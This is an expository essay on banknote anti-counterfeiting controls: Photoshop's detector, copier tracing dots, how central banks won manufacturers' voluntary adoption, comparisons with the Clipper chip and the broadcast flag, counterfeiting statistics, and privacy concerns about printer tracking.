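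A detector can wrongly refuse a picture because it misidentifies the picture as a banknote, or because it correctly identifies a banknote that the user is entitled to reproduce. The watermark detector seems to have been very good at avoiding the first error. Murdoch could not create a single picture that it misidentified as a banknote, and he concluded that its designers preferred missing some banknotes to blocking innocent pictures. Most complaints were about the second kind of refusal.

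*Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (The Register, 2004) describes the case of Jason Sheldon, a British graphic designer whose company made advertisements and CD covers that featured money. He had written permission from the Bank of England to reproduce its notes, but Photoshop refused to process them. Adobe's support staff first told him that he shouldn't be scanning banknotes at all, then advised him to ask the Bank of England for special notes that Photoshop would accept, but the bank had never heard of them.

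US rules allow anyone to publish a colour picture of a banknote without individual permission if it is one-sided and either less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the real note's length and width. The publisher must destroy the files and printing plates after their final use. Bradner observed that the Secret Service's web page showed a sample banknote in this way, and that the agency could not have made the page in Photoshop CS with a current $20 note. *Anti-counterfeiting software* (Homren, 2004) reprinted Bradner's objections in a newsletter about books on coins and paper money, whose readers could have good reasons to illustrate a real note.

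No detector could apply the US rules on reproducing banknotes when a user opens a file, because the rules depend on what the user does later. Software can measure the image in pixels, but the user might print it at any size, print on both sides of the paper, or keep the file afterwards. The software therefore blocks every protected note it recognises, which is a simpler and much stricter rule than the law.

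The central banks replied that lawful users could get pictures from an official source. In its 2004 announcement, CBCDG promised that in countries where the technology restricted copying, the central bank or another authority would supply banknote images for reproduction under its own rules. Adobe gave the same advice and told Americans to contact the Bureau of Engraving and Printing for images that Photoshop could open. This is a reasonable answer for a magazine that needs a picture of a $20 note, but it depended on each country's authority having the images. The Bank of England did not have them when Sheldon asked in January 2004.

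Official images also can't replace a photograph in which money happens to appear. In December 2025 a photographer photographed a receipt with some cash beside it, edited the raw file and found that Photoshop 2026 would not open the result. In *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it*, Ripps (2025) complained that he had not tried to print anything and that the US rules did not forbid opening such a picture. An Adobe community manager replied that the central banks had asked for the feature and gave him a link. Ripps pointed out that this did not answer his question. The refusal that Connor had called essentially a first version still caught an innocent user 22 years later, though one complaint can't show how often this happens.

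### Who could still copy a note

A user whom Photoshop CS refused could turn to an older version of the program or to some other image editors, which had no detector. Many banknotes also lacked the watermark. Bradner found that Photoshop recognised the new $20 note, €10 and €20 notes, three Canadian notes and the English £20. It did not recognise his $1, $10, $50 and $100 notes, an old $20, or English £5 and £10 notes. Photoshop did refuse a £10 note that Murdoch tried, so the result may have depended on the design or the scan.

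The detector was not secure against a skilled programmer either. Murdoch thought its method was hard to reconstruct, but that the detector would probably be comparatively easy to bypass. Keeping the algorithm secret helped to prevent people from designing pictures that it would miss, but did not stop them from disabling the detector in their own copy of a program.

*No can scan* concluded that the system "can never work", because central banks could never persuade every maker of graphics software to adopt it. The conclusion holds for determined counterfeiters. Professionals with printing plates and special paper did not depend on Photoshop, and an amateur willing to look for another program could find one.

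The central banks mainly wanted to deter casual counterfeiters, such as the office worker whom the National Research Council had worried about in 1993. Murdoch and Laurie accepted that a removable detector might be good enough for this. Someone who tries to scan a note on impulse may give up when a warning appears. Switching to another image editor might not help, because the scanner software or printer driver could contain the same detector. Engadget's *Fun with Photoshop* adds, from a talk by Murdoch, that some printers alter colours that appear in banknotes, for example by turning orange into brown. A casual counterfeiter could therefore meet several obstacles, though each was avoidable.

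### Why a banknote is an easy target to detect

Both systems only have to find a signal that the central bank put into the note's design, so they avoid the difficult problem of deciding whether a picture looks like money. Ordinary documents are unlikely to contain the signal by accident, so errors are also low.

The central bank can't add rings or a watermark to notes already in circulation, so Photoshop CS opened the old $20 but refused the new one. The old note was still valid, so a counterfeiter could choose to copy it. This gap closes as old notes wear out and shopkeepers become more suspicious of them, but that may take many years.

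Partial pictures are less of a problem, as long as enough of the signal survives. The watermark is spread through the artwork, so a small square of the £20 note was enough for a refusal. The rings are more vulnerable to cropping because a copier needs a complete constellation, so designers repeat them across the note.

The main weakness of this approach is that the detectors, though very reliable at recognising the issuer's signal, do not test whether someone could spend the copy, which is what the central banks care about. The fluttering $20 flag could not have deceived a shopkeeper, but Photoshop refused it because enough of the watermark remained from the image of a real note that the artist had presumably used. The software should open a convincing $20 note drawn by hand, because the drawing would not contain the watermark. Similarly, a copier can refuse an otherwise blank sheet with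 five small circles on it and still copy an old banknote that has none.

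## How the controls were adopted without a law

A central bank can print a signal on its notes, but the signal does nothing until a copier or program detects it. Central banks make neither, so they had to persuade the companies that do. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from EFF, which requested records from ten US federal agencies under freedom of information law. In December 2008 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing released letters, minutes and emails, which the *List of Documents Produced to EFF FOIA Request* dates to between 1995 and 2008. Because these records come from one American agency's files, they show more about what central bankers wanted than about what manufacturers thought.

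### The study group and the copier makers

In January 1993 the Group of Ten central banks, European banknote printers and Australia founded Special Study Group 2 (SSG-2) to find ways to stop counterfeiting with colour copiers and scanners. SSG-2 negotiated with the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA), whose members made every colour copier in the world at the time. Armand, the French central banker who chaired SSG-2's steering committee, described its first two and a half years in a letter to Alan Greenspan, chairman of the US Federal Reserve (Armand 1995).

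By then the two sides had discussed three systems. One was a common mark on banknotes that copiers would recognise. Armand wrote that Omron had developed it for the JBMA, which supports the hearsay that Omron invented the EURion constellation. SSG-2 expected new copiers to include the detector from August 1996. Another system traced a fake note to the copier that made it. The JBMA had developed it voluntarily, and it was already in operation.

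The manufacturers resisted the third system, in which central banks would add special fibres to banknote paper and copiers would detect them with microwaves. The central banks liked it because they could protect a note without redesigning it. SSG-2 also thought counterfeiters would struggle to defeat two unrelated detectors by trial and error. But the JBMA had never used microwaves in copiers and feared compatibility problems, and SSG-2 conceded that a second detector would make copiers more expensive.

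The steering committee decided to send several heads of delegation to Japan to settle the matter. Three years later, according to minutes that the Bank for International Settlements (1998) circulated, the system's developers had switched from microwaves to radio waves but still had to convince the JBMA. The manufacturers could evidently say no to the central banks, at least for several years.

### How police traced a copier

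Police needed to read codes from many manufacturers' machines, so the JBMA gave them a program called BITMAP. It ran on an ordinary Windows computer with a desktop scanner and came on a floppy disk with a manual and a list of contacts at each manufacturer. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997) described the program in a letter to the Secret Service and attached the JBMA's draft rules for distributing it.

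Under those rules, a country's central bank or police headquarters would request the software, and the JBMA would check the request with SSG-2's secretary or the country's embassy in Japan. A named custodian had to promise to keep a register of any copies and to let nobody else ask about the software's details. Once the country had paid, the JBMA would send it a single master set.

An investigator with a suspect note scanned it and ran the program. *Tracking dots in printers* reports that the program revealed only the manufacturer, whereas the JBMA described it as a way to identify the specific copier. Both descriptions fit if the program extracted a code that the manufacturer then matched to a machine. The bureau told the Secret Service to raise any concerns about slow answers with the JBMA. In June 1998, SSG-2 asked its members to report any manufacturer that was not providing information.

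According to the same history, each manufacturer sent the JBMA a list of codes every year. The draft rules require a yearly report from each manufacturer, but only to name its contact person. The bureau expected a new list of covered machines with each upgrade, every two or three years. The yearly contact reports are therefore better documented than the yearly lists of codes.

It is also unclear whether BITMAP read the yellow dots. *Tracking dots in printers* treats BITMAP as the name of the yellow-dot arrangement, but the bureau's letter mentions a separate "Add-Dot tracing system" that had not changed. That name fits the yellow dots at least as well, and the bureau did not explain how the two systems differed.

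By 1998 some 23 countries were receiving the software, according to *Tracking dots in printers*. That figure is plausible because the JBMA had planned for 22 countries in 1998 and eight more in 1999. The *Distribution list of the Tracing System* has 11 typed entries from May to September 1998, for eight central banks and three police forces, and more entries in handwriting. Morocco, Latvia, South Korea, Mexico and Cyprus are on the list but did not attend SSG-2's meeting in June 1998, so the software had spread beyond the central banks that negotiated over it.

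The service was cheap. The JBMA had paid for everything until 1997, when it proposed to charge each country ¥500,000 for a licence and ¥200,000 for each later upgrade. Its six-year budget was ¥29 million, or about $240,000 at the time. Manufacturers would contribute ¥500,000 each towards this, for a total of ¥5 million, which implies that only ten companies were involved. The budget covered the decoding software but not the cost of making copiers print the marks.

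### When the tracing system began

Some accounts date the tracing marks to the 1980s and others to 1993. The earlier date comes from Crean, who said in 2004 that Xerox had pioneered the technology about 20 years before. Quartz's *Computer printers have been quietly embedding tracking codes in documents for decades* (2017) repeats that date but cites press coverage from 2004, so it adds no independent evidence. Crean's date is still plausible, because manufacturers had reason to worry by the mid-1980s. A 1985 US advisory report, reprinted in the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations from Previous National Materials Advisory Board Reports*, warned that good colour copiers would spread within five years.

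*Tracking dots in printers* gives the later date, but says only that the system "seems to" have started in 1993. SSG-2 began work in January of that year. Armand said that tracing was operational by July 1995, but not when it began. The National Research Council's committee was still discussing serial-number marks as a proposal in 1993, which suggests that they were not yet standard or that the committee did not know about them.

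The two dates probably refer to different events. Xerox built a mechanism for its own machines around the mid-1980s, if Crean remembered correctly. The industry's shared system, with software that let police in many countries read the marks, was running by July 1995 and may have started two years earlier. The shared system matters more for the history of tracing, because a Xerox code from 1985 would have been little use to police who didn't know about it.

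### Winning over software and printer companies

SSG-2 considered scanners connected to personal computers a greater threat than copiers. By June 1998 it had paid Digimarc to develop the first phase of a watermark system, due to finish that November. Digimarc explained that software could intervene when a user scanned a note, opened the file or printed it. The central banks liked the idea but worried that hackers would break the software, that companies would adopt it slowly, and that royalties might have no upper limit.

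SSG-2's members paid for the development themselves. The group's budget up to mid-2000, including Digimarc's first phase, was £350,000, and members tentatively set aside another $1.5 million for later phases. From 1999 they shared costs according to the size of each country's economy and weighted votes similarly. Every member contributed to every project, even those that would not benefit it directly. Route Fifty reported that the Federal Reserve allocated $2.9 million to research on deterring counterfeiting in fiscal 2003, but some of that money may have gone to other projects.

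This spending let the central banks offer companies a finished detector for free. In May 2000 the Group of Ten governors publicly called on the industry to support the system, and Fraud Intelligence's *Making money* reported that the central banks were considering extending it to every kind of copying device. SSG-2 became the CBCDG, which continued the negotiations. By March 2004, according to Central Banking's *Central Banks close the net on counterfeiters*, the central banks had "successfully persuaded" manufacturers of scanning and printing technology.

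Inkjet printers, which the 1993 committee had thought expensive to equip, were part of the programme by then. In a January 2004 draft statement, Foster (2004) wrote that all major inkjet suppliers were cooperating voluntarily and gradually adding the measures to their products. The suppliers had also agreed not to reveal how the technology worked or when they would introduce it.

The central banks had to keep these companies satisfied. A week after the online outcry over Photoshop began, Richard Wall of the Bank of Canada tried to reassure Connor in an exchange that Foster (2004) forwarded to colleagues. He wrote that the system was meant to deter "casual or inadvertent copying", and that its weaknesses came from compromises to avoid disturbing users. He added that several central banks had changed how they supplied images because of an earlier conversation with Adobe. The Bank of Canada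 was preparing pictures for graphic artists, and the European Central Bank planned to put unmarked ones on a restricted website. Connor replied that this helped but did not fully solve the problem. Adobe still needed to know how small or distorted a picture of a note had to be for Photoshop to open it, and he warned that the dispute might start to hurt the company's sales and brand.

The CBCDG has grown from 27 members in 2004, according to the Bank for International Settlements, to the 36 central banks and note printing authorities it now lists. Most are European. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and South Africa also belong, but China, India and Brazil do not. Mitchell reported that the group renewed Digimarc's contract two years early, with the new agreement running from January 2023 to the end of 2029. In 1998, SSG-2's members worried about relying on one company because they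 had agreed that no feature of the euro notes should have a single supplier. By 2029 they will have worked with Digimarc for more than thirty years.

Less is known about the tracing arrangement today. *Tracking dots in printers* reports that the American manufacturer Lexmark joined the JBMA's work in 2008. It also reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, built its own service, BITMAP, which investigators used for other documents as well as banknotes.

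### A law in reserve

The central banks considered making the controls compulsory while they were negotiating. In July 1995 Armand's committee thought that governments might eventually have to ban imports of colour copiers and scanners without adequate controls, and it set up a small group of experts to study the legal questions. That month SSG-2 also proposed that each country examine whether it could require the new features by law. The US Treasury's chief lawyer agreed to look into it, according to minutes that Ferguson circulated (*ACD Steering Committee Meeting*, 1995). Singapore's import ban took effect less than two years later, though no known document connects it to SSG-2.

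The European Central Bank pursued the idea of a law the longest, from 1998 until at least August 2004, which suggests that it did not expect every manufacturer to cooperate voluntarily. But only the European Commission can normally propose EU laws, and no such law followed. It is unclear how seriously the Commission considered one. When the EU revised its main regulation on euro counterfeiting in December 2008, it required banks and other businesses that handle cash to check notes before putting them back into circulation, but it placed no duty on companies that make copiers or software.

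A *voluntary agreement under threat of regulation* is a commitment that companies accept without a legal duty, partly because they expect a government to impose something worse if they refuse. A company that refuses faces no penalty, but its refusal makes a law for the whole industry more likely. Under a statute, the company would face a penalty for refusing whether or not it had ever agreed to the rule. If the choice were free, the government would do nothing.

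The tracing marks seem to fit this definition because, by Crean's account, foreign concerns led Xerox to develop its mechanism. SSG-2's discussion of legislation in 1995 is weaker evidence, since the tracing system was already running. That discussion could still have pressured manufacturers to add banknote detectors, which their copiers did not yet have.

Adobe's decision was closer to a free choice. The company had rejected earlier versions of the detector, and no released email contains a threat against it. In talking points from September 2004, Foster (2004) described the manufacturers' support as voluntary and thanked them for it. But Connor's draft had referred to "government requests", and the European Central Bank was seeking a law that would have covered Adobe's products in Europe. Adobe could reasonably have taken the possible law into account even if nobody mentioned it.

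### Why the manufacturers agreed

Five conditions together are a good explanation of why the controls spread without a law. There were few manufacturers, the controls cost little per machine, and the companies all feared regulation. Customers lost little that they could see, and the companies kept the controls secret.

The conditions work together, as a simple comparison shows. A company should accept a control if

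*c* + *s* < *p* × *r*,

where *c* is the cost of adding the control, *s* is the profit from sales it would lose, *p* is how much its refusal would raise the chance of regulation, and *r* is what that regulation would cost it. If refusing would raise the chance of an import ban by 20 percentage points, and the ban would cost the company $50 million, then it should accept any control that costs less than $10 million in total.

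The small number of manufacturers made the controls easier to adopt without a law. About ten companies belonged to one association, so any one company's refusal had a large chance of wrecking the arrangement. The association also reduced the sales a company would lose by adopting the control, because if every copier had it, customers couldn't switch to a rival that didn't. Software had more potential suppliers, since anyone can write an image editor, but a few companies supplied most of the popular programs and printers.

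**Low cost.** The National Research Council had described the marking circuit as cheap, and software companies received their detector free. The microwave detector is the best test of whether low cost mattered. Manufacturers accepted the common mark but resisted the microwave detector, which was more expensive and used unfamiliar technology, although the central banks, the possible import ban and the secrecy of the talks were the same in both cases. Cost may not have been the only reason, because the manufacturers' own side had developed the common mark but not the microwave detector.

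Fear of regulation may have encouraged companies to adopt the controls. An import ban would have hit all the JBMA's members because they exported copiers to the countries considering it. No member could have avoided the ban by refusing to add the controls while its competitors cooperated. This fear is well documented for Xerox and plausible for the other copier makers, but there is little direct evidence that the software companies shared it.

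**Most customers noticed little loss.** Few people buy a copier to reproduce banknotes, and hardly anyone notices the yellow dots. When Photoshop's refusals became visible, Connor immediately began to worry about sales. Designers who worked with pictures of money did lose something, but they were a small share of Adobe's customers.

Secrecy made the controls easier to introduce, because customers could not object to controls they had never heard of, or choose a printer without them. It mattered less for keeping the controls, since both seem to have survived for many years after the public learned of them in 2004. By then, the main competing products had similar controls.

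The tracing marks and the banknote detectors both had most of these five advantages, so their success can't show which ones were necessary. Two American controls from the same period lacked several of them, and both failed.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, three months after SSG-2 began work, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government decrypt them. The National Security Agency had designed it. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's secret key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen to a suspect's calls. Each call would also carry a block of data identifying the chip, so investigators would know which key to request.

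Private companies were free to ignore the chip. The government tried to create a market by buying Clipper phones and making them easier to export than other encryption products. AT&T agreed to build the chip into a telephone security device, but few private customers wanted one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could forge the identifying data and so use the encryption without giving the government access. The project had effectively ended by 1996.

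The government persuaded AT&T, a large manufacturer, to cooperate on the Clipper chip, but it could not persuade AT&T's customers. The chip's biggest disadvantage was that customers could see what they were losing. People buy encrypted phones to keep their calls private, and it was public knowledge that the government would have a key to phones with the chip. By contrast, a copier that won't copy banknotes still does almost everything its owner bought it for.

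The chip also had too many potential competitors. Phil Zimmermann had released the free encryption program PGP in 1991, and foreign companies could sell encryption without giving the US government a key, so other encryption would have remained available even if every US telephone maker had cooperated. The industry had little shared fear of regulation because a US law could not reach most of those rivals. The chip was also an extra cost for anyone who could use free software instead. The government kept the encryption method classified but announced the chip's purpose, so the secrecy caused distrust without preventing a public debate.

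### The broadcast flag

The broadcast flag was a code in a digital television signal that marked a programme so that receivers would restrict its redistribution, for example over the internet. The programme's supplier added the code, so the device only had to look for it, as with the banknote controls. In November 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, ordered manufacturers to make new digital television receivers comply with the flag from July 2005.

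The American Library Association and several other groups challenged the order, and a federal appeals court struck it down in May 2005, before it took effect. The court held that Congress had given the FCC authority over broadcasts, but not over what a receiver does with a programme after the broadcast has ended. Some members of Congress tried and failed to give the FCC that power, and the agency formally deleted the rule in 2011.

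The broadcast flag failed in court because the regulator lacked legal authority. Voluntary agreements don't need that authority, so the ruling doesn't test the five conditions. The industry's behavior afterward is a better test, because manufacturers could still have adopted the flag by agreement, as copier makers had done with the tracing marks, but the industry as a whole did not.

Recognising the flag would probably have added little to the price of a television, so cost does not explain this. Manufacturers no longer shared a fear of regulation after the court removed the penalty and Congress declined to restore it. Copying also harmed film studios and broadcasters, whereas recorder makers profited from customers who wanted to copy. In the comparison above, *p* × *r* had fallen almost to zero while *s* remained.

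The other conditions were only weakly met too. Many companies made televisions, recorders and tuner cards for computers, and hobbyists wrote their own recording software. The FCC had also debated the rule in public, which gave opponents time to organise, and had issued an official decision that they could challenge in court. Nobody could have brought such a case against the tracing system in 1995, because almost nobody outside it knew it existed.

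Viewers would also have noticed the restrictions. In May 2008 some users of Microsoft's Windows Media Center could not record certain NBC programmes because Microsoft had chosen to obey a copy-control flag in the broadcast. They complained within days.

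## What is known about their effect on counterfeiting

Most major copier makers adopted the tracing marks and banknote detectors, but no published study appears to have measured how much counterfeiting either control prevented. Central banks and police publish counts of fake notes, and Canada's go back to the early 1990s. These counts are enough to reject some claims about the controls, but not to measure how well the controls work.

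### Three effects that need different evidence

A control could deter people from trying to copy a note, stop the people who try, or help police find them afterwards.

Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure because a person who decides not to counterfeit leaves no record. A researcher would have to show that people who knew about a control tried to counterfeit less often than similar people who didn't know about it. The tracking dots were almost unknown before late 2004, so any deterrent effect must have come mostly after that.

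When detection software blocks an attempt to copy a banknote, there is no fake note to count. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) includes a model of how counterfeits move from the printer to the shop. The model puts the notes that machines refuse to print in a "virtual" store, which is always empty. A log of refusals would provide the missing count, but the central banks say their system doesn't track what users do. A central bank could instead ask volunteers to copy a note on home equipment, with and without the detector, and record how many succeed.

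Tracing counterfeiters should be the easiest effect to measure. Police would need to count how many fake notes they examined, how many had a readable code, how many codes led to an owner, and how many of those owners were convicted. They would also have to estimate how many of those people they would have caught without the codes. No such figures seem to be public.

### Home printers and US counterfeits

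Digital equipment became the main source of fake dollars in the United States while the controls were spreading. It accounted for less than 1% of the counterfeit notes detected there in 1995 and 54% by 2005, according to the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006). The 1995 figure may leave out some copiers, because the 1993 committee had attributed only 90% of fakes to lithography.

A Treasury report to Congress in 2003, which the council cites, counted counterfeiting operations instead of notes. Fewer than 20% of the operations that the authorities shut down in 1995 involved digital equipment, compared with 93% in fiscal 2001. Digital equipment accounted for a much larger share of operations than of notes because a person with a home printer makes a few notes at a time, while a press can print thousands.

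The value of fakes passed in the country stayed roughly constant, at $40–50 million a year, so home printing seems to have replaced older methods more than it added to them. The Secret Service gave the council this breakdown for fiscal 2005:

| Printing method | Value passed in the US | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ink-jet printers | $29.2 million | 52% |
| Laser printers and copiers | $2.2 million | 4% |
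| Offset presses in the US | $2.3 million | 4% |
| Offset presses abroad | $21.2 million | 38% |
| Intaglio presses abroad | $1.4 million | 2% |

The small figure for laser printers and copiers is the best statistical evidence for the controls. These machines had used tracing marks and banknote detectors the longest. Copier-made fakes totalled $6–8 million in 1992, so their value had fallen by about two-thirds or more, even though colour machines had become much cheaper and more common.

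But ink-jet printers also improved in those years. The National Research Council judged them attractive to every class of counterfeiter that used digital equipment, because they were cheap and printed in fine detail. It thought laser printers suited mainly small runs. Counterfeiters may have given up copiers because ink-jet printers were better, rather than because copiers blocked banknote copying.

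Ink-jet suppliers were still adding detectors in 2004, so the 2005 figures are too early to show whether that effort worked. There is little later evidence. *Digital Printing of Counterfeit Currency*, published by the counterfeit-detection company FraudFighter, reports that the US government recovered more than $88 million in fakes in 2013 and that over half came from home ink-jet or laser printers. If that is right, the digital share had not fallen much in eight years. The company also retells a news story about a Florida woman who scrubbed the ink off $5 notes and printed scans of $50 and $100 notes on them with an HP ink-jet. HP's printer drivers had contained the detector since at least 2004, though she may have scanned older notes that lacked the watermark.

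### Canada's peak and fall

Canada had one of the worst counterfeiting waves of any rich country, and its records cover the whole period. The early figures come from the Bank of Canada and the Department of Justice Canada's *A Typology of Profit-Driven Crimes*. The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006* covers the peak, Bank of Canada (2021) gives the 2011 count, and *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*, from the national police (RCMP), starts in 2014.

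| Year | Counterfeits passed | Per million genuine notes | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 21,200 | | |
| 1995 | 49,413 | | Tracing system in operation |
| 1998 | 122,015 | | |
| 2004 | 552,700 | 470 | CDS announced |
| 2005 | 402,568 | 326 | |
| 2006 | 287,088 | 221 | |
| 2011 | 52,239 | | First polymer notes |
| 2014 | 62,418 | 36 | |
| 2015 | 16,445 | | |
| 2024 | 22,478 | 9 | |
| 2025 | 42,204 | | |

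The peak rate of 470 per million comes from *Are the world's major currencies easily counterfeited?*, an article on the personal finance website lovemoney, so it is less reliable than the central bank's own counts. The 2014 rate is from the Bank of Canada's *Regarding the prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025), a template for sworn evidence in counterfeiting trials, and the 2024 rate is from the trade publication Currency News.

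The tracing system did not prevent the Canadian wave of counterfeiting. It was running by July 1995, and nine years later Canadians were receiving eleven times as many fakes.

The timing looks better for the Counterfeit Deterrence System, since the count fell by 27% in the year after its announcement. But the Bank of Canada attributed the decline mainly to a more secure series of notes and to the police, who had broken up several counterfeiting operations. It also credited stricter courts and better checking of notes by shops. It did not mention controls in copiers or software.

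Polymer notes have received too much of the credit for the fall in Canadian counterfeiting. Coin World's *Canada's use of polymer for notes thwarts forgers* (2016) cites a report that polymer caused a 74% drop in 2015. But the number of counterfeits had already fallen by more than 90% between 2004 and 2011, the year the first polymer notes appeared.

Laser printers and copiers could still produce counterfeits in large numbers long after both controls were in place. In 2014 the RCMP recorded 32,008 counterfeits printed with toner, 42% of all those passed or seized. In 2015 it recorded 3,245. One group of counterfeiters could account for a change that large, but the published figures don't show who made the notes.

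### Why a fall does not isolate the controls

A single counterfeiting operation can change a whole country's figures. According to the Bank of Canada, counterfeiters in Windsor, Ontario, put 70,000 fake $100 notes into circulation starting in 2001. That is more than half the number of fakes recorded in all of Canada in 1998. When police close such an operation, the national count can drop sharply even if copiers and printers have not changed.

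Redesigned notes also make it hard to isolate the effect of detection software. The new $20 note had both better features for cashiers to check and a watermark for Photoshop to detect. If fakes of the new note were rarer, we could not tell from the total number of fakes which change was responsible.

The number of counterfeits also depends on how much people use cash. The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) gives a count of 444,000 counterfeits, 20% fewer than the year before. That is 14 per million genuine notes, among the lowest rates since the euro began. The 2024 count was 554,000, or 18 per million, a rise of about 90,000 that the bank linked to exceptionally low numbers after the pandemic, according to Eunews' *False euros on the rise* (2025). People who pay by card give counterfeiters fewer chances to pass a note, so the pandemic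 could have reduced the count without any new security measure. The newest figures, for Germany in the first half of 2026, show about 30,000 counterfeits, 4.3% fewer than in the previous six months, according to the Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation*.

The number of counterfeits per million genuine notes can overstate a decline in counterfeiting, because it also falls when central banks issue more notes. In Canada, the number of fakes passed fell by 64% between 2014 and 2024, but the rate per million fell by 75%.

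Counterfeiters could also return to printing presses. The National Research Council warned in 2007 that small print shops were closing and selling their equipment for as little as a tenth of its original price, which made a garage workshop affordable for petty criminals. In Canada, counterfeits printed on offset presses rose from 65 in 2015 to 121,438 in 2025, or 62% of all fakes passed or seized that year, while toner accounted for 2%. These shares don't reflect what shopkeepers received, because police seized most of the 2025 fakes before anyone spent them, and one raid on a press can yield a large number of notes.

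All these counts include only the fakes that someone noticed and reported, and people have a reason not to report a fake because they lose its value when they hand it in. The Secret Service estimated that up to five times as much counterfeit money circulates as it recovers each year.

Comparisons between countries don't isolate the controls' effect either. The National Research Council quoted an industry estimate of 5 counterfeits per million notes for the US dollar, 65 for the euro, 160 for the British pound and 1,000 for the Canadian dollar. The Canadian estimate is about three times the official rate for 2005, but the differences are large even with the official figure. The controls can't explain them, because all four issuers belonged to the central banks' group and people in all four places bought copiers from the same manufacturers. Russia, which isn't a member, recorded one counterfeit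 per million notes in 2025, according to Business Magazine's *One Counterfeit Note for Every Million in Russia, Central Bank Reports* (2026).

### A comparison that would help

A better test would compare protected notes with unprotected notes of the same value. The old and new $20 notes were good candidates in 2004, because both were valid money and Photoshop blocked only images of the new one.

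Suppose home-printed fakes of a protected note fall from 10,000 to 4,000 a year after detectors spread, while fakes of an unprotected note fall from 10,000 to 8,000. Better policing and lower cash use should affect both notes, so the decline in fakes of the unprotected note is a rough estimate of their effect. Without the detector, there would have been about 8,000 fakes of the protected note, which suggests the detector halved them.

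The researcher would then have to rule out the new note's visible features as the cause. One way is to look at fakes made on offset presses, which a detector in a home printer doesn't affect. If the number of offset fakes of the protected note also halved, the visible features would be the better explanation. This test is imperfect because a counterfeiter with a press may still prepare the image in Photoshop.

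Some counterfeiters would probably copy the unprotected note instead, which would make the detector look more effective than it was. This may have happened in Canada, where Coin World reported that many of the fakes police received in late 2015 imitated older paper notes. But paper notes were also easier to imitate convincingly, and counterfeiters may have chosen them for that reason alone.

The Secret Service could attempt this comparison because it classifies every fake it receives by source and records the results in a database. Outsiders can't make the comparison for Canada, because the RCMP's public tables list printing method and denomination separately and leave out the series.

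### Counterfeiters caught through the dots

It is very hard to find publicly documented prosecutions in which the dots provided the decisive lead. Dutch investigators were tracing counterfeits through printers' serial numbers by 2004, but evidence that police used the method does not show that it led to convictions. *Tracking dots in printers* describes a Europol database, in-house decoding and training courses in several countries, but does not name any counterfeiter who was imprisoned because of the dots.

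Such cases may still exist. A serial number could lead police to an address where they find a printer and a stack of fake notes, and the prosecutor can then rely on the notes in court without mentioning the code. Police also had a reason to keep the method secret. Europol's continued investment suggests that investigators found the service useful, though by 2007 it was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros.

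Tracking dots can help trace only counterfeits made on machines that print them. The known dots come from colour laser printers and copiers, which produced only 4% of the fake money passed in the United States in fiscal 2005. The National Research Council described counterfeiters with ink-jet printers as "almost impossible to track", because they print at scattered places and irregular times. The share that dots could have helped trace was much higher in Canada in 2014, when toner accounted for 42% of fakes.

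### Whether raising the effort is enough

The central banks aimed their system at casual counterfeiters, who may give up when they meet a small obstacle. CBCDG calls the system one of several layers of protection. The National Research Council concluded that blocks in printers and software "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting" but do not deter a determined hacker.

The council had no measurements to support the word "undoubtedly". In its 2006 study, it had rated the Counterfeit Deterrence System against each class of counterfeiter by reasoning about their methods, and had acknowledged that nobody could know how effective any feature was without measuring the flow of fake notes.

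Even a small reduction in counterfeiting could justify the controls' low direct cost. Digital equipment produced about $31 million of the fakes passed in the United States in fiscal 2005. If that total was 10% lower than it would have been without the controls, they prevented about $3.5 million in losses that year, more than the $2.9 million that the Federal Reserve had allocated to research on deterring counterfeiting in fiscal 2003. This comparison leaves out the manufacturers' costs, the refusals of lawful work and the loss of privacy.

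Sceptics can point out that the National Research Council attributed the largest increase in fake $20 notes to opportunists, the casual counterfeiters whom the controls were supposed to discourage. The Council also expected advances in printing to defeat any security feature that relied on the look of a flat printed image, and it recommended features that a home printer can't reproduce, such as windows and special materials in the paper.

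The council's model gives another reason to prefer such features. It compares a feature that prevents 10% of counterfeiting attempts and 90% of attempts to spend a fake with one that does the reverse. Both let 9% of potential fakes into circulation. But cashiers keep catching the easily recognised fakes at later sales, so the first feature leaves only about a third as much counterfeit money in circulation. The percentages are illustrative, but they show why a block on copying may be less useful than a note that cashiers can check, even when both initially let through the same share of fakes.

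The sceptics are right that the controls did not make home counterfeiting rare. By 2005, home printers produced half of the fake money passed in the United States, and counterfeiting in Canada grew for nine years with the tracing system in place. The central banks' more modest claim is still plausible. It fits the fall in copier-made fakes, but nobody has shown how much of that fall the controls caused.

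## Uses beyond counterfeiting and the dispute over privacy

A printer puts the same dots on a fake banknote, a forged ticket and a protest leaflet, so police can use them to investigate almost any colour page. Only law or policy could limit their use to counterfeiting cases. The law professor Anita Ramasastry wrote in *Printers and Privacy* (2005) that no US law did so when the dots became news.

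### Function creep and undisclosed purposes

*Function creep* is the use of a system for purposes other than the one that justified it. For example, a city might install cameras to collect road tolls, and the police might later search the recordings for stolen cars. If the police had planned the searches from the start and the city had mentioned only the tolls, the case would be different, because the city would have misled people about the purpose rather than changed it. A law against new uses can prevent function creep, but not a hidden use that was part of the original plan. People can debate a hidden use only if someone discloses it.

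The dots are hard to classify because nobody publicly announced their purpose when manufacturers introduced them. The best evidence of it is Armand's 1995 letter to Greenspan, which described tracing as a way to find the copier used to make a fake banknote. Counterfeiting therefore seems to have been the justification for the system, at least among the people who negotiated over it.

Investigators had a reason to trace leaked documents through copiers long before tracking dots existed. In 1971 activists raided a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent copies of its files to newspapers, and the FBI tried to find the copier they had used. According to Anzuoni's *Tracing Paper*, Xerox identified the model as its 660 and handed over a list of customers who leased one, then refused to help further. A serial number on each page would have narrowed that list to one customer. More than 200 agents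 worked on the case, but the FBI never prosecuted anyone for the raid. Tracing leaks was therefore a foreseeable use of the dots, though no known record shows that their designers had it in mind.

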